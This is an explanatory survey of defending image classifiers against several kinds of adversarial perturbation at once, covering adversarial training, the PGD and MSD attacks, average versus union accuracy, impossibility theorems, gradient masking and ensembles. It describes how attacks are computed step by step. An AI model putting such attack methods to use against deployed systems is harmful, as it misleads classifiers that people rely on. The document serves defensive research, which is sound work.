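# Defending neural networks against several perturbation types at once with ensembles and compression

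## What is a perturbation type, and what does robustness to several mean?

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an image classifier is a neural network that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. It may label a photograph of a dog as a frog if a faint pattern is laid over it, even though a person still sees a dog. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first demonstrations to 2004, on spam filters. In 2013, two research groups independently found that they could produce such inputs quickly, including for neural networks, by using gradients computed from the model itself.

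Researchers have since built many defences, but most cover a single kind of alteration. A network hardened against faint noise often fails when an attacker instead changes a few pixels drastically or tilts the picture. One remedy is to train a single network against several kinds of alteration. Another is to combine several networks, each hardened against one kind. This multiplies the computation needed to run the system, so some researchers also compress the result. Whether any of these approaches works depends on what counts as a kind of alteration and what it means to resist more than one.

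### Attackers and adversarial training

In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, weights and any defences. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or build an attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target. Black-box attacks are more realistic, but researchers still test against white-box attacks to examine the worst case.

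A network's accuracy under attack can depend heavily on how the attack is computed. Many results in this field use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, with 10,000 set aside for testing (*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, 2026). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network on CIFAR-10 that classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% against attacks computed on an undefended copy and transferred to it, 64.2% against attacks computed on a separately trained copy with the same defence, and 45.8% against attacks computed on the network itself. The permitted size of change was the same for all three attacks.

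The defence in that experiment was adversarial training, which is still the basis of most work on the problem. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ is the network's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the correct label. S is the set of changes the attacker is allowed to make, δ is one such change, and E is the average over images. The attacker solves the inner part by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer part by finding weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

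Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates the solution. PGD starts from a random point inside the permitted region around the image. It computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each input value affects the loss, and takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the permitted region, PGD moves to the nearest point inside it. It then repeats this process. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps for every training image and updated the weights using the altered image and its correct label. Each step needs its own gradient computation, so adversarial training takes several times as long as ordinary training.

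Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, gives the procedure a theoretical justification. It implies that the gradient at the worst-case change is the right one for the outer problem. Its assumptions do not strictly hold here, since PGD finds only an approximate worst case and common networks are not smooth functions. But Mądry and colleagues found empirical evidence that PGD comes close enough. On each of several test images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. Gradient methods are therefore unlikely to find a much worse nearby input, although one may still exist.

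Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs still classified correctly after an attack. Any measured value is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it but not raise it. The network that scored 45.8% against twenty steps of PGD scored 56.1% against a single-step attack.

### Norms, rotations and weather

The set S in the formula depends on the perturbation type. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe the attacker's options by a type and a strength, which is the radius ε. For the most studied types, the radius limits the size of the change as measured by a mathematical norm, and three norms dominate the literature.

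A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, which give the red, green and blue values of 1,024 pixels on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses the customary radii on this scale, which are 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. Screens and image files divide the same scale into 255 brightness steps, which makes the radii easier to compare.

| Norm | What it measures | Usual radius | Spread evenly over all 3,072 values | Concentrated on as few as possible |
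|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest single change | 8/255 | 8 brightness steps each | Still 8 steps at most for any value |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the summed squares of the changes | 0.5 | About 2.3 steps each | One value by half the full range |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 12 | About 1 step each | Twelve values from black to full brightness |

An ℓ∞ attacker changes every value a little. An ℓ1 attacker can put the whole budget into a few values and turn four black pixels white, which changes twelve colour values. In real pictures the budget can usually cover more than twelve, because few values start at exactly black. A mid-grey value reaches the end of the scale after half the distance, so it uses half as much of the budget as a black one. Croce and Hein calculated that, for a picture with random pixel values, the most damaging ℓ1 step typically changes more than 2ε values,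 which here means about 24 or more, still under 1% of the image.

These regions overlap near the original image but differ farther from it. Noise that moves every value by the full 8 steps has an ℓ1 size of about 96, eight times the ℓ1 radius, and an ℓ2 size of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 radius. Conversely, changing one value from black to full brightness stays within the ℓ1 radius but is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit. A guarantee for one region therefore doesn't cover most of the other, and in practice, robustness to one type often fails to transfer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) notes the same of language models, where a model that resists swapped words can still be vulnerable to paraphrases.

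The norm also changes the steps an attack takes. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) explains that the steepest step under ℓ∞ shifts every input value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. Under ℓ2, the step follows the gradient. Under ℓ1, it changes only the value with the largest gradient. This is slow, so practical ℓ1 attacks change several values at a time.

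Other perturbation types do not fit a norm. A picture rotated by a few degrees looks the same to a person, but nearly every pixel near an edge has changed, so the ℓp distance is large. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) let an attacker rotate CIFAR-10 images by up to 30° and shift them by up to 3 pixels. Trying all 775 combinations of 31 angles and 25 shifts on each image reduced a standard network's accuracy from 93% to 3%. Gradient methods such as PGD, the standard attack for norm-bounded perturbations, work much less well here because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, and they get stuck on a low one. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic image shifts.

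Weather effects are another family of perturbations. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced test images with snow, frost and fog generated by an algorithm, without an attacker. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) described attacks that adjust the intensity and direction of the snowflakes, or the parameters of the fog, to make the network fail. Light snow adjusted this way caused more errors than heavy random snow.

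Dai and colleagues list more types, including colour shifts and patches, where the attacker may change a small part of the image in any way. No such list is complete. "Robustness to several" usually means robustness to types that the defender knows in advance and can train against. An attack of a type the defender did not train against is called unforeseen, and is harder to defend against.

### Average and union accuracy

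Suppose a defender has settled on n perturbation types, each with its radius, so that the attacker's options are the sets S₁ to Sₙ. For one test image, let cᵢ be 1 if the network classifies the image correctly under every change in Sᵢ, and 0 if some change in Sᵢ breaks it. Then:

- robust accuracy against type i: Aᵢ = the mean of cᵢ over all test images
- average accuracy = (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / n
- union accuracy = the mean over all test images of min(c₁, …, cₙ)

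The minimum in the last line means that an image counts only if no attack of any type succeeds on it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, gave the same definitions in terms of errors. They thought the average shows most clearly how robustness to one type trades off against robustness to another, and that the union better measures security, since an attacker can choose the most effective type for each image.

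Average accuracy and union accuracy can differ widely. If three attacks each break three of ten images, robust accuracy is 70% against each attack, and average accuracy is also 70%. If the first attack breaks images 1 to 3, the second 4 to 6 and the third 7 to 9, only image 10 is classified correctly under all three attacks, and union accuracy is 10%. If all three attacks break the same three images, union accuracy is 70%, although the accuracy against each attack is the same as before.

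The two networks above show the highest and lowest union accuracy possible given their single-attack accuracies. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest single-attack accuracy, because every image that the strongest attack breaks counts as a failure. It also can't fall below 100% minus the sum of the separate failure rates, here 100 − 30 − 30 − 30 = 10%, which it reaches when no two attacks break the same image. Between these limits, union accuracy depends on how much the failures overlap, so measuring it requires checking each image against every attack. Reporting only the worst single attack, one of the options that *MultiRobustBench* (2023) considers, doesn't distinguish the two networks, because both score 70%.

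Published union accuracies tend to be near the upper limit. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports a CIFAR-10 network with robust accuracies of 73.6% for ℓ∞ at 2/255, 65.3% for ℓ2 at 0.5 and 59.9% for ℓ1 at 12. Its union accuracy is also 59.9%, so the ℓ1 attack succeeded on practically every image where either of the other attacks did. The average is 66.3%, which in this case is fairly close to the union accuracy.

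Average accuracy can be much higher than union accuracy when a network is very weak against one perturbation type. Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against ℓ∞ attacks alone and measured accuracies of 50.7% against ℓ∞, 57.3% against ℓ2 and 16.0% against ℓ1. The average is 41.3%, but the union accuracy is 15.6%. The gap can be even larger with more perturbation types. One network in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) averages about 44% over twelve attacks but has union accuracy close to zero. Papers still summarize robustness by averages, as *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) does, and readers cannot work out the union accuracy from them.

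All these figures depend on the radii, and there is no natural way to equate 8 brightness steps of noise with 12 units of ℓ1 change. Jin and colleagues also trained and tested at larger radii, 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 1.5 for ℓ2, with ℓ1 still at 12. Union accuracy was 37.5%, and the weakest type was now ℓ2, at 37.6%, while ℓ1 had become the strongest, at 52.6%. The weakest type therefore depends partly on the chosen radii. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) found that the ranking of competing defences also changes with ε, even within a single norm. A robust accuracy is close to meaningless without its perturbation type and radius, and a union accuracy needs the type and radius of every perturbation it covers.

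### Ensembles, gates and compression

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one prediction, for example by averaging their scores or taking a majority vote. For several perturbation types, the natural members are specialists, networks each trained against a single type. An ensemble of three full networks needs about three times the memory and computation of one. Tramèr and Boneh point out that two classifiers, each robust to a different type, may form an ensemble that is robust to neither.

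A gate is a trained component that uses the input to set each specialist's weight or to select a single specialist. Selecting one saves computation because the others don't have to run. The gate also gives the attacker a new target, because a change to the image can mislead it as well as the specialists. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses a gate of this kind. It reports a union accuracy over the three norms of 18.23% on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes, which is low but higher than the 15.86% of the better of two competing methods.

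Pruning makes a network smaller by removing weights. Unstructured pruning sets the individual weights that seem to matter least to zero, which saves storage but speeds up the network only on hardware or software that can skip the zeros. Structured pruning removes whole filters (the pattern detectors in an image network's layers) or whole blocks, so the smaller network runs faster on ordinary machines. The usual criteria for which weights matter are based on accuracy on clean images, which may be the wrong test for a defended network. *Masking Adversarial Damage* (2022) is one attempt to find a network that is both sparse and robust.

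Quantization keeps the weights but stores them, or computes with them, at lower precision. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cuts the memory for the weights to a quarter. It also rounds every weight slightly, so the compressed network differs slightly from the one that went through adversarial training.

"Compression" here means pruning or quantizing the model. Compressing the input image, for instance by saving it as a JPEG to try to remove the attacker's noise, is a separate idea with its own literature. Attackers can counter it by changing the JPEG encoding directly, as one of the attacks built by Kang and colleagues does.

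## Why does a defence against one perturbation type fail against others?

Robustness often fails to carry over from one perturbation type to another because the regions that different attackers can reach overlap only partly. Better training cannot always give a network both kinds of robustness. Tramèr and Boneh analysed a classification problem simple enough to solve on paper and proved that, for some pairs of perturbation types, no classifier can be robust to both.

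### One strong feature and many weak ones

Their problem has two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d + 1 numbers. The first, x₀, is a strong feature that equals y with high probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The rest, x₁ to x_d, are weak features. Each follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But for an example of class +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 10,000 × 0.03 = 300 and a standard deviation of √10,000 = 100, so it is positive about 99.9% of the time. One classifier could predict the class from the sign of x₀ alone and another from the sign of this sum, and both would do well on unperturbed inputs.

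An ℓ∞ attacker can change every number by up to 2η = 0.06. Subtracting 0.06 from each weak feature of a +1 example moves its mean from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean for a −1 example. The sum now averages −300, and the classifier that relies on it is wrong about 99.9% of the time. The strong feature x₀ only drops from 1 to 0.94, so the predictions of the classifier that relies on x₀ don't change.

An ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 has the opposite effect. Changing x₀ from +1 to −1 uses the whole budget and defeats the classifier that relies on x₀. The same budget applied to the weak features would lower their sum only from 300 to 298. Reversing them all would take 10,000 × 0.06 = 600, or 300 times the attacker's budget.

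By Theorem 1, every classifier, even one that uses both sources of information, has an adversarial error (one minus robust accuracy) of at least 1/2 when averaged over ℓ∞ attacks of radius 2η and ℓ1 attacks of radius 2. A classifier that always answers +1 achieves this bound. Union accuracy can't exceed average accuracy, so it is also at most 50%.

Suppose the classifier receives an input whose strong feature indicates +1 and whose weak features indicate −1. This could be a +1 example whose weak features an ℓ∞ attacker has reversed, or a −1 example whose strong feature an ℓ1 attacker has reversed. Both attacks produce such inputs with the same distribution, so the classifier cannot distinguish between them, and either answer will be correct under one attack and wrong under the other. The same holds for inputs with the signs reversed, so the accuracies against these two attacks always add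 to exactly 100%. Any stronger attacks within the same radii could only lower this total.

Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations. A pair meets their formal definition if every classifier has an average adversarial error of at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this threshold equals the error rate of guessing. The definition is less suited to problems with more classes, because with ten classes the threshold is only 10%, while guessing has an error rate of 90%.

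Whether robustness to one perturbation type excludes robustness to another depends on the radii as well as the norms. In a variant with at least 200 weak features and η = 2/√d, Tramèr and Boneh cut the ℓ∞ radius to 1.5η, raised the ℓ1 radius to 3, and constructed a classifier with a union error of at most 35%. The classifier adds up the features' contributions and predicts the sign of the total. The strong feature contributes +3 or −3 depending only on its sign, and the weak features of a +1 example together contribute 4 on average. The ℓ∞ attack lowers that 4 to −2, which leaves a total of +1. The ℓ1 attack turns the +3 into −3, which leaves slightly under +1. The total therefore favours the correct class on average under either attack, although random variation in the weak features still causes many errors.

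### Hiding the strong feature by moving it

Theorem 2 applies the same reasoning to ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. Here the features lie on a two-dimensional grid, like pixels, and the strong feature varies a little around +1 or −1. A rotation or shift can move it to any of N positions. For example, shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction give 7 × 7 = 49 positions.

A classifier can resist these movements by ignoring all N positions and relying on the weak features elsewhere, which look the same wherever they end up, but an ℓ∞ attacker can reverse those features. If it relies on the strong feature instead, it resists the ℓ∞ noise, but an attacker can move that feature to hide it among the weak ones. By Theorem 2, any classifier's average adversarial error is at least 1/2 − O(1/√N), so the possible advantage over guessing shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N as the attacker gets more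 positions to choose from.

For any finite N, robustness to one attack therefore only approximately excludes robustness to the other, but the conflict can still be severe. For N = 49 and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh describe one classifier with less than 10% error under the ℓ∞ attack and another with less than 10% under the spatial attack. They estimate numerically that any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5% across the two attacks.

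These theorems show that a defence can fail for reasons other than poor training or a small network. In the toy problem, more data and computation would not help, because the attacked inputs don't contain enough information. Tramèr and Boneh caution that distributions like theirs are much simpler than real data and don't necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. People can recognize a dog through faint noise, with a few pixels altered, or with the picture slightly tilted, so photographs must contain some features that survive all three. Tramèr and Boneh hypothesize that current networks rely on superficial statistics that share some properties with the toy features.

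### A milder conflict between noise and colour

Xie, He and Fang (2026) made a more recent argument that doesn't assume any particular distribution of images. In *TaFD*, they compared norm-bounded noise with colour shifts using the gradient g of the loss with respect to the input. For a small radius ε, the worst-case loss under an ℓ2 attack is approximately the ordinary loss plus ε times the length of g, so robustness to ℓ2 noise requires g to be short.

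Robustness to colour shifts calls for a gradient perpendicular to every direction in which a colour change can move the image. These directions form a subspace V. The network must also still respond to whatever distinguishes the classes. Xie and colleagues express this as a requirement that g · u ≥ C, where u is a direction that matters for the task and C is a required margin. The shortest gradient that meets the requirement has these lengths:

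- with no condition on colour: C / ‖u‖
- perpendicular to all colour directions: C / dist(u, V)

Here dist(u, V) is the distance from u to the nearest point of V. If u makes an angle of 30° with V, this distance is half the length of u, so colour invariance requires a gradient twice as long and doubles the first-order damage from ℓ2 noise. At 60° the gradient needs to be only about 15% longer. At 90° colour is irrelevant to the task, so colour invariance does not conflict with robustness to ℓ2 noise.

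The effect also works in the other direction. If a network's gradient is as short as possible, it points along u, which leaves the network partly sensitive to colour. This result is much weaker than Theorem 1, though. It shows a trade-off between robustness to the two types, and the trade-off may be small. It also assumes small perturbations, and the proof covers the norms between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ but not those two themselves.

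### What happened on photographs

Tramèr and Boneh also trained real networks, each against a single perturbation type. On CIFAR-10 they used an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255, half the usual value, and an ℓ1 radius of 2000/255, or about 7.8. The ℓ∞-trained network had 71.0% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks but only 16.4% against ℓ1 attacks, and its union accuracy over both types was also 16.4%. It classified 92.0% of unaltered images correctly, so ordinary testing would not have revealed this weakness.

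The ℓ1-trained network did much better against the perturbation type it was not trained on. It scored 66.2% against ℓ1 and 53.4% against ℓ∞, with a union accuracy of 53.1%. The complete exclusion described in Theorem 1 therefore did not occur on real images, at least at these radii.

Robustness to rotations and shifts was harder to combine with robustness to ℓ∞ noise. The same ℓ∞-trained network had a union accuracy of 8.7% when the attacker could choose either ℓ∞ noise or a rotation of up to 30° combined with a shift of up to 3 pixels. A network trained only on rotations and shifts had an accuracy of about 83% against them and 0.0% against ℓ∞ noise.

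These results date from 2019, but the weakness persists. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports tests on ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. Robust accuracy was on average 23.5 percentage points lower against the worst case over several norms than against ℓ∞ attacks alone, and the ℓ∞-trained models were consistently weakest against ℓ1 attacks. Training against one norm also remains common. Of the 30 defences that *Adversarial Frontiers* collected for its tests, 22 used ℓ∞ attacks alone in training and only one used several norms.

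The problem also occurs in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) compared PGD, which slightly changes every pixel of an image, with MalGuise, which makes sparse changes to the program file while preserving its structure. Training against MalGuise gave no robustness to PGD, and training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise. Increasing the PGD training radius from 2/255 to 8/255 did not reliably help either.

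### Threshold filters on handwritten digits

Tramèr and Boneh could see what one of their defended networks had learned. They had trained it against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on MNIST, a dataset of small images of handwritten digits in which most pixels are either black (0) or white (1).

Nearly all the filters in the network's first layer had very small weights. The three exceptions each had a single large weight, and computed one of these functions of a pixel's brightness x:

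- ReLU(a · (x − 0.3))
- ReLU(a · (x − 0.7))

Here a is a positive constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a filter outputs zero unless the pixel is brighter than the threshold.

Thresholding filters defend effectively against the attack used in training. An ℓ∞ attacker can brighten a black pixel only to 0.3 and darken a white pixel only to 0.7. Neither change crosses a filter's threshold, so no filter switches on or off.

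An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker can raise a few pixels well above 0.3, which switches the filters on and masks the rest of the signal. Under all of Tramèr and Boneh's attacks combined, the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy was 12.1% against ℓ1 and 11.3% against ℓ2. An undefended network's was 12.4% and 8.5%, so the ℓ∞ defence gave almost no protection against these attackers.

The filters also made the weakness hard to find. At a black pixel, the filter's output is zero and stays zero under any small enough change, so its gradient is also zero. The gradient therefore gives PGD no indication that the loss, which is flat near this point, would jump if the pixel were brightened far enough. This defect, in which gradient-based attacks fail although adversarial inputs exist, is called gradient masking.

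The ℓ∞-trained network's measured accuracy depended heavily on whether the attack used gradients. Under ℓ2 PGD, which uses gradients, the network appeared to be 78.1% accurate, better than the 74.7% of a network trained against ℓ2 attacks. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the network's predicted labels, reduced the ℓ∞-trained network's accuracy to 14.0%. The ℓ2-trained network still scored 81.7% against that attack, so its robustness was genuine. For ℓ1, the ℓ∞-trained network scored 66.9% against a gradient-based attack and 15.0% against a label-only attack.

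Training produced these filters because they work well against ℓ∞ noise, and the masking was a side effect. Tramèr and Boneh found the same filters in networks they trained on all three norms together, so training on more attacks did not remove the problem.

Ordinary photographs have fewer purely black and white pixels, so simple thresholds are less useful. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞-trained network kept 52.7% accuracy under the label-only ℓ1 attack, but only 19.4% and 17.6% under two gradient-based attacks. The network really was vulnerable to ℓ1 perturbations, and its gradients evidently helped PGD-style methods find that weakness.

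### Specialists tested on one another's attacks

*More or Less (MoL)* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) trained specialists for six perturbation types and tested each specialist against all six. The experiments used Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. The perturbation radii were 12 for ℓ1, 1.0 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞, and rotations went up to 180°. The table gives each network's accuracy in percent before any compression.

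| Network | Unaltered images | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | Fog | Snow | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.02 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 25.69 |
| ℓ1 specialist | 54.46 | 36.39 | 17.44 | 1.18 | 3.26 | 3.19 | 19.69 |
| ℓ2 specialist | 49.05 | 38.99 | 27.90 | 9.80 | 2.35 | 2.63 | 16.03 |
| ℓ∞ specialist | 42.75 | 31.56 | 22.07 | 21.88 | 2.04 | 2.11 | 15.56 |
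| Fog specialist | 10.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 56.49 | 1.45 | 3.01 |
| Snow specialist | 41.24 | 2.38 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 5.14 | 18.53 | 13.17 |
| Rotation specialist | 53.95 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 2.49 | 52.29 |

Robustness transferred partly among the three norms. The ℓ∞ specialist's robustness was 22.07% against ℓ2 perturbations, almost the same as against ℓ∞ perturbations, while the ℓ1 specialist's robustness fell to 1.18% against ℓ∞ perturbations.

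The ℓ2 specialist beat the ℓ1 specialist on ℓ1 attacks, 38.99% to 36.39%, even though it was less accurate on unaltered images. One possible reason is that an ℓ1 attack stays within the ℓ2 radius if it spreads its budget over enough colour values, and the ℓ2 specialist has already trained on changes of that size. For example, an ℓ1 change of 12 spread evenly over 144 values has an ℓ2 size of 12/√144 = 1, which is just inside the radius. Another reason may be that ℓ1 training is difficult to do well. Tramèr and Boneh's network overfitted to the ℓ1 attack when each attack step changed the same share of the values, so they had to vary that share at random during training.

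Almost no robustness transferred between the norms and the other perturbation types. The norm specialists all did worse than the undefended network on fog, snow and rotation. Their lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of this. The ℓ∞ specialist kept 70% of the undefended network's accuracy on unaltered images but only 61% on rotated ones.

The fog specialist is the most extreme case. It correctly classified 56.49% of foggy images, close to the undefended network's accuracy on clear images, but only 10.03% of clear ones. Training had evidently fitted it so closely to foggy images that it failed even without an attack.

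The direction of transfer also differs between studies. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network was fairly robust to ℓ∞ noise, while their ℓ∞-trained network was weak against ℓ1 noise. Cheng and colleagues found the reverse, but they used an ℓ∞ radius twice as large, which makes ℓ∞ attacks harder to resist. Their ℓ1 attack may also have been weak, since even their ℓ∞-trained network scored higher against it than against ℓ∞ noise. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) compared 32 attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and recommended measuring transfer over a range of perturbation types and sizes.

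### Gradient conflict and parameter drift

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, measured how fine-tuning (further training) on one attack type changes a network's existing robustness, whereas the comparisons so far were between separately trained networks. They started with a CIFAR-10 network that was robust to ℓ∞ attacks and fine-tuned it for three passes through the data on one attack type at a time. The eleven types were the three norms and eight others, including snow, fog, JPEG distortion and wood-grain patterns. Before and after each round, they measured robust accuracy against all eleven.

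In a table of 121 changes in accuracy, training on ℓ∞ perturbations raised accuracy against ℓ2 by 7.7 percentage points, but training on ℓ2 lowered accuracy against ℓ∞ by 10.5 points. Training on the norms tended to help against the other perturbation types, while training on most of those types tended to reduce robustness to the norms.

Some attacks were much better to train on than others. Summed across all eleven tests, training on Gabor noise (a pattern of fine stripes) gained 71.1 percentage points and training on ℓ1 gained 57.9, while training on wood grain lost 118.9 and training on JPEG lost 99.1. The whole table sums to a loss of 157.8 points, an average of about 1.3 points per entry.

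These numbers aren't necessarily fixed properties of each pair. Wang and colleagues describe the fine-tuning as sequential, so an entry may depend on which attacks came before it. The training was also very short, and in some cases the network became less robust to the attack it was training on. Wang and colleagues suggest that more passes might prevent this.

Their explanation begins with the network's weights. Let θ₁ be the weights after training on type p, and suppose that training on type q then moves them by Δθ. Let R_p and R_q be the expected worst-case losses under the two types, and R_avg their average. For a small movement, the change in R_avg is at most approximately

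−‖∇R_avg‖ · ‖Δθ‖ · cos ψ + ½ · λ · ‖Δθ‖²

Here ∇R_avg is the gradient of R_avg with respect to the weights, ψ is the angle between that gradient and the gradient of R_q, and λ is the largest curvature of R_avg at θ₁.

The part with cos ψ is the improvement from training on q. It becomes smaller as ψ grows, because the changes to the weights that help against q do less for the average. Above 90° they make the average worse. This is gradient conflict. The part with λ is the possible cost of moving far from θ₁, called parameter drift, and it grows with the square of the distance. The average is safe from getting worse as long as ψ is below 90° and

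‖Δθ‖ < 2 · ‖∇R_avg‖ · cos ψ / λ

For example, if ∇R_avg has length 1 and λ is 10, the safe distance is 0.2 when the gradients point in the same direction, 0.1 when they are 60° apart, and about 0.035 when they are 80° apart.

Gradient conflict may not be visible at first. If the network has fully converged on type p, the gradient of R_p is zero, so ∇R_avg points the same way as the gradient of R_q and ψ is zero. The first small step on q therefore barely changes the loss under p. As the weights move further, that loss starts to rise, and training on q does nothing to correct it. This fits Wang and colleagues' view that drift is the main reason sequential fine-tuning fails, and that gradient conflict is the main cause of drift.

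The formula is more useful for understanding the process than for predicting its result, because it describes a single small step along the gradient and fine-tuning takes many. The limit is also conservative, so a network that moves beyond it may still be robust.

No training procedure can get around the exclusion in Theorem 1, because the attacked inputs lack the necessary information. Drift, by contrast, comes from the order of training, and Wang and colleagues found that mixing the attack types throughout training reduces it.

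## Can one network be trained against several types at once?

A single network can learn to resist several perturbation types. Its union accuracy is far higher than that of a network trained against one type, but usually several percentage points lower than it would be if it matched each single-type network on the attack that network was trained against. The main methods differ in which attacks they run on each training image, which also determines how much computation they need.

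### The worst attack or all of them

Tramèr and Boneh proposed two strategies, which later papers call MAX and AVG. Both run a separate attack of each type on every training image. Suppose three attacks on a picture of a dog produce losses of 0.3, 0.5 and 2.0. MAX updates the weights using only the altered image with the loss of 2.0. AVG uses all three altered images and reduces their mean loss. If Lᵢ is the loss after attack i, the two strategies minimize these quantities, averaged over the training images:

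- MAX: max(L₁, …, Lₙ)
- AVG: (L₁ + … + Lₙ) / n

MAX therefore aims at union accuracy and AVG at average accuracy.

Tramèr and Boneh calculated what a network would score if resisting one type of perturbation did not weaken it against the others. Such a network would match each specialist on the specialist's own attack, and its union accuracy could reach the lowest of those scores. The table compares this ceiling with the union accuracies they measured in 2019, in percent. The ℓ∞ radius was 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on MNIST, and the ℓ1 radius was 2000/255.

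| Dataset and attacks | AVG | MAX | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 59.4 | 61.1 | 66.2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 65.2 | 65.7 | 71.0 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotation with shift | 82.9 | 83.8 | 91.4 |

MAX fell 5 to 8 points short of the ceiling but still did much better than any specialist. The best specialist for the first pair had a union accuracy of 53.1%. The worst result came from training on MNIST against all three norms, with radii of 0.3 for ℓ∞, 2 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ1. Union accuracy was only about 50%, partly because of the thresholding filters and the gradient masking they cause.

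The CIFAR-10 networks reached 100% accuracy on their training data, so the shortfall appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorized more because they did not learn features that resist both attacks.

At least some of the shortfall comes from the training method. A rotated CIFAR-10 image has black areas where the picture no longer fills the frame. A simple rule could use these areas to send each image to the matching specialist, which would give an average accuracy of about 77% over ℓ∞ noise and rotations. The AVG network reached only 73.0%, although its inputs contained the same black areas.

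### Choosing the norm at every step

Maini and colleagues argued that separate attacks are short-sighted, because each one searches its own region and ignores the others. They replaced them with a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD). It starts from the unaltered image and repeats four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered image.
2. From that image, take one trial step for each norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest under that norm.
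3. If a trial image lies outside the region allowed for its norm, move it to the nearest point inside.
4. Compute the loss for each trial image, keep the one with the highest loss and discard the others.

The network then trains on the final image, as in ordinary adversarial training.

The best norm can change from step to step. For a short step of size α, the loss rises by approximately α times one of these numbers, where gᵢ is the gradient for input value i:

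- ℓ∞ step: the sum of all |gᵢ|
- ℓ2 step: the length of the gradient, √(Σ gᵢ²)
- ℓ1 step: the largest |gᵢ|

A gradient spread over thousands of values favours the ℓ∞ step, while one concentrated on a few values favours the ℓ1 step. The gradient changes as the attack alters the image, but an ℓ∞ attack must keep taking ℓ∞ steps even where an ℓ1 step would do more damage. It may get stuck at a point where no small move within its region raises the loss. MSD can leave such a point by switching norms, and it stays within the attacker's budget because its final image always lies in one of the three permitted regions.

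MSD has this advantage only because PGD is imperfect. If each separate attack found the true worst case in its own region, the worst of the three would be the worst case overall, and MAX would already train on it. MSD is also greedy. The step that raises the loss most now may lead to a worse position later, so MSD is not guaranteed to beat the separate attacks on every image.

The gains that Maini and colleagues reported in 2020 were large. The table shows union accuracy over all three norms, in percent.

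| Dataset | Radii for ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 | AVG | MAX | MSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3, 2.0, 10 | 34.9 | 42.1 | 58.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.03, 0.5, 12 | 40.6 | 34.9 | 47.0 |

MSD did best on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. MAX beat AVG on MNIST but lost to it on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, the weakest of the three specialists scored 69.2% against its own attack, and MSD was still about 11 points below that ceiling. On CIFAR-10, MSD was less than 4 points below the ℓ∞ specialist's 50.7%.

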